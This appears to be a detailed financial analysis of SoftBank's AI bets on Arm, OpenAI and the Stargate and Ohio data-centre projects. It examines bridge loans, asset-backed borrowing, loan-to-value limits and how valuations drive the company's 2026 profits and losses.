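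The weaker yen also increased NAV in yen terms. The currency fell from about ¥93 to the dollar in March 2010 to ¥162 in June 2026, and most of SoftBank's holdings are now in dollars. Measured in dollars, NAV grew by about 18% a year. Son also pointed to a 15-fold rise between 1994 and 2010, but the footnotes to his chart show that the 1994 figure is SoftBank's market value and the 2010 figure is NAV. The two measures differ so much that comparing one with the other can greatly distort the growth.

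A better test of the target is whether the industry could be big enough to support it. This calculation assumes that investors value AI companies at 20 times their yearly profit. On Son's 2025 assumptions, the ASI leaders would earn up to ¥650 trillion a year and be worth about ¥13,000 trillion. SoftBank would need to own less than 8% of them, which would make the target modest. On the pessimist's assumptions, with revenue at 1% of GDP and a 20% margin, they would earn ¥52 trillion a year and be worth about ¥1,040 trillion. The target would then be close to impossible, because SoftBank would have to own practically the whole industry.

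### The bubble objection

Son bet on the internet in the late 1990s, and SoftBank's shares fell by more than 90% after the market peaked in 2000. He told his interviewer in Riyadh that the company had lost 99% of its value and that he had nearly gone bankrupt twice. Critics say he is now making the same kind of bet on AI with more money.

Son has replied that talk of a bubble insults AI. In his 2026 letter, he argued more calmly that people also doubted the internet before Amazon, Google and Microsoft reshaped whole industries. He wrote that anyone who could travel back in time would invest in those companies.

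An investor can believe in AI and still think its shares cost too much. Son made this distinction himself in Riyadh. According to Wallstreetcn, he said expectations in 2000 had run ahead of reality even though the internet later became much bigger. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between 1999 and 2001 and did not recover until about 2009. An investor who owned them outright could wait, but one who had bought them with borrowed money might have had to sell at the bottom. Investors also had to choose Amazon over the hundreds of internet companies that failed.

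SoftBank's ability to keep its shares through a crash therefore matters more to the company than whether AI is a bubble, and that ability depends on how it pays for the shares.

### Where the money comes from

SoftBank has no fixed investment budget. Goto wrote in his 2026 review that a purchase gets a "green light" if it fits the company's borrowing limits. In the year to March 2026, SoftBank Group invested $44.0 billion. It arranged $15.0 billion of bridge loans, which are short-term loans meant to be replaced with longer-term money, and raised another $49.6 billion by selling holdings and issuing bonds.

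The sales included some of SoftBank's best assets. Between June and December 2025, its holding in T-Mobile shrank from ¥2.2 trillion to ¥0.9 trillion, as it sold shares and their price fell. In October 2025 it sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.83 billion and planned to put some of the proceeds into OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). A year earlier, Son had said in Riyadh that Nvidia was undervalued. He may still have believed this, since SoftBank needed cash and Nvidia shares are easy to sell. But SoftBank gave up its stake in a company that already had the profit margins Son predicts for ASI leaders to buy more of OpenAI, which he hopes will reach them.

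In February 2026 SoftBank promised to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, in three equal payments in April, July and October. A month later, mainly to fund this investment, it signed an unsecured $40 billion bridge loan with five banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Mizuho. The loan falls due on 25 March 2027, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). More than 30 institutions eventually took part, which spread the risk beyond the original five banks.

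By early August SoftBank had drawn $30 billion of the loan and repaid $3.6 billion. It planned to draw the last $10 billion for the October payment, which it has since made. If it did so and repaid nothing more, it would owe $36.4 billion in March. SoftBank had also taken out smaller bridge loans in 2025, and it repaid the remaining $12 billion of those by the end of June.

Goto wants to replace most of the bridge loan with asset-backed finance, because selling shares means giving up any future rise in their price. The simplest kind is a margin loan, in which SoftBank pledges shares to a bank and borrows a fraction of their value. If the price falls too far, the bank can usually demand more shares or cash, and can sell the pledged shares if SoftBank does not provide them. At the end of March, SoftBank owed ¥3.2 trillion on loans secured by Arm shares, ¥1.2 trillion on loans secured by shares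 in SoftBank Corp., and ¥8.2 trillion in bonds, according to the data site Envalith. In July it added $10 billion of financing based on its OpenAI shares.

OpenAI shares are unusual collateral because they don't trade on an exchange, so their value is based mainly on what investors pay in funding rounds. SoftBank agreed to supply $30 billion of the $122 billion round that OpenAI announced in February, or about a quarter. It therefore helped set the price of the shares it later borrowed against. Other investors paid the same price, but it is a less independent measure of the shares' value than a stock market price would be.

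For data centres and power plants, Goto plans to use project finance, in which lenders can claim only the project's own assets and income. SoftBank Group says this limits its risk, "in principle", to the money it puts in. That amount can still be large, and in November SoftBank reported $3.7 billion of losses related to power equipment for American data centres.

### The 25% limit

Goto limits LTV, or net debt as a share of the holdings, to 25% in normal times and 35% in extraordinary times. He also aims to hold enough cash to repay two years of maturing bonds. The LTV limit is a policy, not a covenant in a loan contract, so lenders could not demand repayment just because LTV went above 25%. Goto describes the limit in relaxed terms, saying that a purchase that would break it would "naturally require further deliberation".

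The policy still constrains SoftBank somewhat. Its loan-to-value ratio (LTV) was at or below 21.6% at the end of each of the 21 quarters to June 2026, and its bankers and bondholders would notice if it went higher.

Goto also wrote that SoftBank cannot fully control NAV but can directly control LTV. However, SoftBank only partly controls LTV, because it decides how much it borrows while the market sets Arm's value. On 5 August the holdings were worth ¥69.0 trillion, and the NAV estimate implies net debt of about ¥10.7 trillion, for an LTV of 15.5%. That estimate used the June balance sheet, so it left out the July and October payments to OpenAI. If SoftBank had funded both with ordinary debt, LTV would have been about 19%, and a further 23% fall in the holdings' value would have taken it to the limit.

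Credit analysts were worried before Arm's shares fell. S&P Global Ratings rates SoftBank BB+, one step below investment grade, and lowered its outlook from stable to negative in March 2026 because of the new OpenAI investment. "We see OpenAI as one of its investments with the weakest credit quality," its analysts wrote, as quoted by the capital-markets publication IFR. In *SoftBank Group Announces Follow-on Investment in OpenAI* (2026), Japan Credit Rating Agency also said it wanted to watch OpenAI's business closely.

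According to Wallstreetcn's *S&P downgrades SoftBank's rating to negative* (2026), S&P wanted SoftBank to list more of its companies on the stock market and bring its loan-to-value ratio below 35%. SoftBank's own figure was 20.6% at the end of December, so S&P must calculate the ratio much more strictly.

The yearly cost of insuring SoftBank's debt against default rose to about 3.55% of the amount insured, roughly one percentage point more than for the struggling carmaker Nissan, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank Group CDS Rises to Near Year-High on S&P Outlook Cut* (2026).

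SoftBank's consolidated financing costs rose from ¥165 billion in April–June 2025 to ¥329 billion in the same quarter of 2026, and have since reached ¥462 billion a quarter. Subsidiaries such as SoftBank Corp. pay part of this, but the parent accounted for about four-fifths of the April–June 2026 figure. Goto responds that SoftBank's investments have historically earned far more than its loans cost. They may do so again, but neither Arm nor OpenAI pays SoftBank a dividend, and unrealised gains don't provide cash for interest payments. Until SoftBank sells assets, it has to pay much of the interest from its cash or from new borrowing.

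### Assets that secure their own purchase

This arrangement is vulnerable because the same shares both justify the borrowing and secure it. When investors are excited about AI, Arm's shares rise, NAV goes up and LTV goes down. The policy then gives Goto room to borrow more, and SoftBank buys more OpenAI. When investors lose interest, LTV rises and the collateral shrinks just as lenders become more cautious. Owning four corners offers little protection, because all four depend on demand for AI.

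The bridge loan is a more pressing problem for SoftBank than a forced sale of Arm shares, because SoftBank has to replace or repay it by a fixed date, regardless of market conditions. A forced sale is less likely because SoftBank could pledge many more Arm shares if the price fell. Its Arm stake was worth about ¥40 trillion in early August before subtracting the loans against it, and those loans came to only about 8% of the stake's value.

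By 11 November SoftBank's shares had more than halved from their June peak, and Goto said it was not the time to invest aggressively, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). The article also quotes analysts at the Australian bank Macquarie, who still had confidence in SoftBank's balance sheet. Two weeks later the shares fell another 15% in one day, to their lowest level since July 2025, after Arm's shares dropped and OpenAI's rival Anthropic made a shaky stock-market debut (Morningstar, *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year*, 2026).

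SoftBank got out of its last crisis by selling assets, cutting its LTV from 20.4% in March 2022 to 8.0% in June 2023. Most of the reduction came from selling its stake in Alibaba, whose value had little to do with the start-ups that were losing money. SoftBank no longer has a comparable asset, having sold its Nvidia stake and most of its T-Mobile stake. It still owns part of SoftBank Corp., a steady telecoms business, but that stake was worth only about ¥3 trillion in August after subtracting the loans against it. To raise very large sums in an AI crash, Son would have to sell shares in Arm or OpenAI, the two companies he has told shareholders he cannot do without.

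## How the investments in Arm, OpenAI and Stargate have fared

SoftBank's investment in Arm has been very successful. Its investment in OpenAI has gained value only on paper, and most of its share of Stargate does not exist yet.

### Arm

SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 for about ¥3.3 trillion, or $32 billion. Arm was worth about ¥24 trillion by June 2024 and about ¥61 trillion in June 2026. Its shares have since fallen a long way, but the purchase would still look excellent even if they halved again.

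Arm's value has risen much more than its revenue. The table splits that rise into revenue growth, the higher price investors pay for each dollar of revenue, and the weaker yen.

| | At purchase | June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $1.5 billion | $5.2 billion | 3.5 times |
| Value per dollar of revenue | $21 | $72 | 3.4 times |
| Yen per dollar | 103 | 162 | 1.6 times |
| Value of Arm | ¥3.3 trillion | ¥61 trillion | 18.5 times |

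Investors' expectations therefore account for about as much of the increase as business growth does, and expectations can change in weeks. The value of SoftBank's nearly 90% stake in Arm, before subtracting the loans against it, fell from roughly ¥53 trillion at the end of June to about ¥40 trillion in early August. Arm's results don't explain a fall of that size. In AllMind's transcript of the August briefing, Goto reported revenue of $1.3 billion for April to June, up 22% from a year earlier. Arm's forecast for the next quarter, about $1.38 billion, was higher than analysts had expected.

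In SoftBank Group's *FY25Q2 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2025), an investor said that SoftBank itself accounted for 15–16% of Arm's revenue. Arm's finance chief, Jason Child, replied that SoftBank's payments had risen from $50 million a quarter to about $178 million in roughly a year. The money pays for licences and for design work on AI chips that SoftBank hopes to sell. Arm does real work in return, but growth paid for by its majority owner is weaker evidence of demand than growth in sales to Apple or Google.

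SoftBank has sold very little of Arm. It raised about $4.9 billion by listing roughly a tenth of the company in 2023, and has since raised about five times as much by borrowing against its remaining shares. By November 2025 it had increased its Arm-backed loan from $13.5 billion to $20 billion without pledging more shares, and it borrowed another $5 billion in September 2026.

### The AGI CPU

Arm used to make its money by licensing designs to other companies and collecting a royalty on each chip they sold. In March 2026 it announced its own chip, the AGI CPU, a general-purpose processor for data centres that run AI agents. Despite its name, the chip has no special connection to human-level AI.

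Orders for the chip had passed $2 billion by August, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026). That equals about five months of Arm's current revenue, a good start for a first product. Goto said demand had exceeded SoftBank's and Arm's expectations, and that the chip could save up to $10 billion per gigawatt of data-centre capacity compared with the older x86 design. That would be a fifth of Stargate's planned cost of $50 billion per gigawatt. This is a seller's best-case estimate, so the typical saving is probably much smaller.

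Selling chips also costs more than licensing designs. SoftBank's AI computing division, mainly Arm and the chip designer Ampere, lost ¥322 billion between April and September 2026, up from ¥47 billion a year earlier. 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026) attributes the larger loss to research and development. Losses are normal for a company entering a new market, but $2 billion of orders does not show that Arm will earn the money back.

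Accelerators, the chips that do most of the computing when AI models are trained and run, would be a bigger opportunity. In November 2025, Child said that winning even about a tenth of Stargate's capacity could be worth tens of billions of dollars. He also warned that such chips usually take several generations to become competitive, and that Nvidia was on its seventh. Nine months later, Nvidia became the exclusive chip supplier for SoftBank's largest planned data centre, in Ohio, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*. SoftBank has therefore given the most valuable part of the order to a company it hoped to compete with, though Arm may still earn royalties there because Nvidia uses Arm designs in its own processors.

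### OpenAI: $64.6 billion for about 13%

SoftBank first invested in OpenAI in autumn 2024, with $500 million from its second Vision Fund. It later bought shares from OpenAI employees, invested $30 billion under a 2025 agreement, and promised another $30 billion in February 2026. News reports put its total at either $54.6 billion or $64.6 billion. Both are right. The lower figure is the total at the end of the half-year, and the higher one includes the last $10 billion, which SoftBank paid a day later, on 1 October.

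| Date | Total paid | Value of the stake | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | $34.6 billion | $79.6 billion | $45.0 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $54.6 billion | $99.6 billion | $45.0 billion |
| 1 October 2026, at the same share price | $64.6 billion | $109.6 billion | $45.0 billion |
| November 2026, at OpenAI's new valuation | At least $64.6 billion | About $160 billion | About $95 billion |

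The first two rows use SoftBank's own valuations, and the other two are calculations. The stake's value rose by $20 billion between March and September only because SoftBank invested another $20 billion.

The last row depends on a funding round that values OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. SoftBank took part, but Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) does not say how much it paid. OpenAI originally wanted up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and had raised $11 billion by early November. That amount is less than 1% of the company at the new price, which is now used to value the rest of the company too.

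Nobody has offered SoftBank $160 billion for its OpenAI shares, and few buyers could. OpenAI negotiated the November round after postponing its stock-market listing, according to *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026). Sources in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) called the round an "opportunistic" bridge to the listing. Even a listing would not turn the gain into cash quickly, because large shareholders usually have to wait months before they can sell, and trying to sell 13% of a company tends to push the price down. Three years after Arm's listing, SoftBank still owns nearly all of the shares it kept. So far, it has raised cash from its OpenAI stake mainly by borrowing $10 billion against it.

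The gain on OpenAI has moved the second Vision Fund from an overall loss to a profit. Clavel (2026), in *Message from SoftBank Vision Funds CEO*, reported that the Vision Funds made investment gains of $45.9 billion in the year to March 2026, including $44.7 billion from the second fund. That brought the second fund's total gain since it began to $21.8 billion. Since OpenAI alone had gained $45.0 billion, the fund's other investments must have lost about $23 billion overall. This is consistent with Son's 2023 argument that one or two smash hits would pay for all the failures. The fund's whole profit therefore depends on the estimated price of OpenAI, which is unlisted.

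Son has a personal interest in that price. On the November 2025 call, an investor pointed out that Son owns more than 17% of the second fund and asked why SoftBank had not bought the OpenAI shares directly. Goto answered that a minority stake in a private company fitted the fund's purpose and that the board had confirmed the decision. The explanation is reasonable, but SoftBank's shareholders bear the debt behind the investment while Son receives part of the gain through the fund.

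### Stargate: $500 billion promised

In January 2025, Son stood beside President Donald Trump to announce an investment of up to $500 billion in Stargate, according to Japan Today's *SoftBank reports 3rd quarter loss weeks after announcing AI investment with Trump*. Progress was slower than the announcement suggested. "We need to take our time to prepare a model case for Stargate," Goto said later that year, explaining that many partners had to agree (Fortune, 2025).

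By September 2025, Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, was operating, and the partners had named five more. They had planned about 7 of the 10 gigawatts they were targeting, with more than $400 billion of investment over three years.

Most of that capacity belongs to projects that OpenAI is developing with Oracle, the American software and cloud company. SoftBank, the partner in charge of Stargate's finances, was responsible for two sites with a combined 1.5 gigawatts, about 15% of the total announced for Stargate. In November 2025, ten months after the announcement, an investor asked whether SoftBank would expand its involvement. Goto replied that it was "not currently considering participation" in the Oracle project. He added that SoftBank had not settled the financing for its own two sites, so he could not yet say what they would cost.

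| Project | Planned size | Developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Part of the 7 GW | Oracle and OpenAI | Operating by September 2025 |
| Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas | 1.5 GW | SoftBank and OpenAI | Work had begun at Lordstown by September 2025; financing unsettled that November |
| Pike County, Ohio | 10 GW | SB Energy, a SoftBank company | OpenAI signed as tenant in August 2026; no final agreement with the county by 18 November |
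| France | 5 GW | SoftBank | Announced in May 2026 |

SoftBank Group said in *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate* that Lordstown was on track to open in 2026 and that SoftBank's two sites could reach the full 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months, or by about March 2027. Two months later, Muppidi (2025) reported in *SoftBank to Invest Up to $3 Billion in Factory* that SoftBank would instead spend up to $3 billion to use the former car plant at Lordstown to make equipment for OpenAI's other data centres. A factory may be a sensible use of the building, but it does not itself add computing capacity.

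### Ohio and France

SoftBank's plans are now much larger than its original part of Stargate. The Pike County campus would occupy the site of a former uranium enrichment plant and have 10 gigawatts of power generation and 10 gigawatts of data centres. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost as much as the whole of Stargate.

The project has secured OpenAI as a tenant on a 20-year lease, and Nvidia is guaranteeing part of the financing and investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Kanchwala reports that the guarantee covers the first 5 of 10 gigawatts, while Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, puts it at 4.25 of 8. The smaller figures may leave out power for cooling and other equipment. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, says OpenAI will take most of the site.

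The lease makes SoftBank even more dependent on OpenAI. SoftBank owns part of OpenAI, has borrowed against the shares, and will now rely on OpenAI's rent to recover the cost of the buildings. If OpenAI ran short of money, its shares would lose value and its rent payments would be at risk. Nvidia's guarantee reduces that risk for the first phase, but someone else will have to bear it for the rest.

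*OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site* (Shillcock, 2026) reports that construction should take six years, so the campus would open in full around 2032. Local officials were still asking residents for comments in November. Under the terms Pike County (2026) proposed, SB Energy would build up to 17 data-centre buildings and pay about $1.5 billion in place of property taxes. Most of the money would come from yearly payments for each working building, and the county would receive none of these payments for buildings that are never built.

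France is at an earlier stage. SoftBank had announced that project less than a month before Son counted it towards his four corners.

### The equipment loss

SoftBank has already lost $3.73 billion on American data centres that it has not built. Its subsidiary Silver Bands 7 had been reserving factory capacity and ordering power equipment for several projects, and had paid suppliers $9.48 billion by the end of September 2026. The projects' requirements then changed, and SoftBank revised its orders. The loss consists of $2.85 billion in unrecoverable deposits and $880 million in costs for changing and settling contracts.

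SoftBank said in its slides that the loss was unrelated to the Pike County campus. If so, it must relate to other projects, which SoftBank did not name. The suppliers also gave SoftBank the right to discounts of up to $2.1 billion on future orders over ten years, under certain conditions. SoftBank has not counted these as an asset because the amount is uncertain. If it used them all, the net loss would fall to about $1.6 billion.

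SoftBank gave up about 30% of what it had paid because it committed the money before it knew what it needed. Ordering early can still be reasonable, because manufacturers of large gas turbines have waiting lists of several years and a developer who waits for a final design may get no power. Son's forecasts encourage committing early, since a company that expects superintelligence by 2028 can't wait until 2027 to join the list.

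### Why the profit and the loss both depend on valuations

SoftBank's net profit of ¥5.0 trillion for the year to March 2026 was the largest ever for a Japanese company, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SoftBank Group Posts 5 Trillion Yen Annual Net Profit* (2026). Investment gains on OpenAI were ¥6.73 trillion, more than the entire profit. Gains elsewhere in the portfolio were lacklustre in the final quarter, according to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Profit Jumps, Emboldens Masa Son to Bet More on OpenAI* (2026). Six months later SoftBank reported a quarterly loss of ¥1.1 trillion, while analysts had expected a profit of ¥129 billion, according to 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026).

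SoftBank's accounts treat its two main holdings differently. OpenAI is an investment, so a rise in its estimated value counts as profit. Arm is a subsidiary, so SoftBank's results include Arm's sales and costs but not changes in its share price. Arm's share price does affect SoftBank's net asset value (NAV), which is why NAV can move very differently from profit.

| Period | Net profit or loss | NAV at the end | Main influence |
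|---|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2026 | +¥5.0 trillion | ¥40.1 trillion | OpenAI's valuation rose |
| April–June 2026 | +¥0.3 trillion | ¥72.3 trillion | Arm's shares soared, which raised NAV but not profit |
| July–September 2026 | −¥1.1 trillion | ¥59.8 trillion | No new OpenAI gain to cover the equipment loss and other costs; Arm's shares fell |

SoftBank left its valuation of OpenAI unchanged between July and September. Without a gain on OpenAI, its investments as a whole lost a little money, and it had no large gain to offset its interest payments, Arm's research costs and the equipment loss.

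In its next results, for October to December, SoftBank will record a gain of about $50 billion, or nearly ¥8 trillion, if it accepts OpenAI's new valuation in full. It might choose a lower figure, as it did in September 2025, when it allowed for risk by valuing OpenAI slightly below the price in a share sale the following month. Even so, SoftBank could report the largest quarterly profit in its history without having sold any OpenAI shares.

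### After the November results

SoftBank's finances were in better order at the end of September than the loss suggests. Its loan-to-value ratio was 15.9%, well below the 25% limit, and its cash had more than doubled in three months to ¥5.0 trillion. By 15 September, six months before the March 2027 deadline, SoftBank had repaid its most urgent debt, the $30 billion drawn from its bridge loan. It also cancelled the remaining $10 billion. Most of the debt remains in other forms, because SoftBank replaced the loan partly with an $11.9 billion term loan, the extra borrowing against Arm, and $7.35 billion from contracts to sell all its Intel shares later. It then issued bonds to pay for October's OpenAI instalment.

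SoftBank's shares rose nearly 14% on 10 November, before the company published its results, but were still down about a third over the year, according to Kageyama. They fell as low as ¥2,950.5 in the sell-off of 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off* (2026). At that price the company was worth about ¥17 trillion, compared with ¥37 trillion on the day before the June AGM. The ¥17 trillion was 28% of September's NAV, but this comparison somewhat exaggerates the discount, because Arm's shares had fallen since September and NAV must have fallen with them.

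Goto also changed his tone. In August he called an LTV of 13% "even too safe" and said SoftBank probably needed to invest more. In November, days after SoftBank had joined OpenAI's latest funding round, he warned against investing aggressively.
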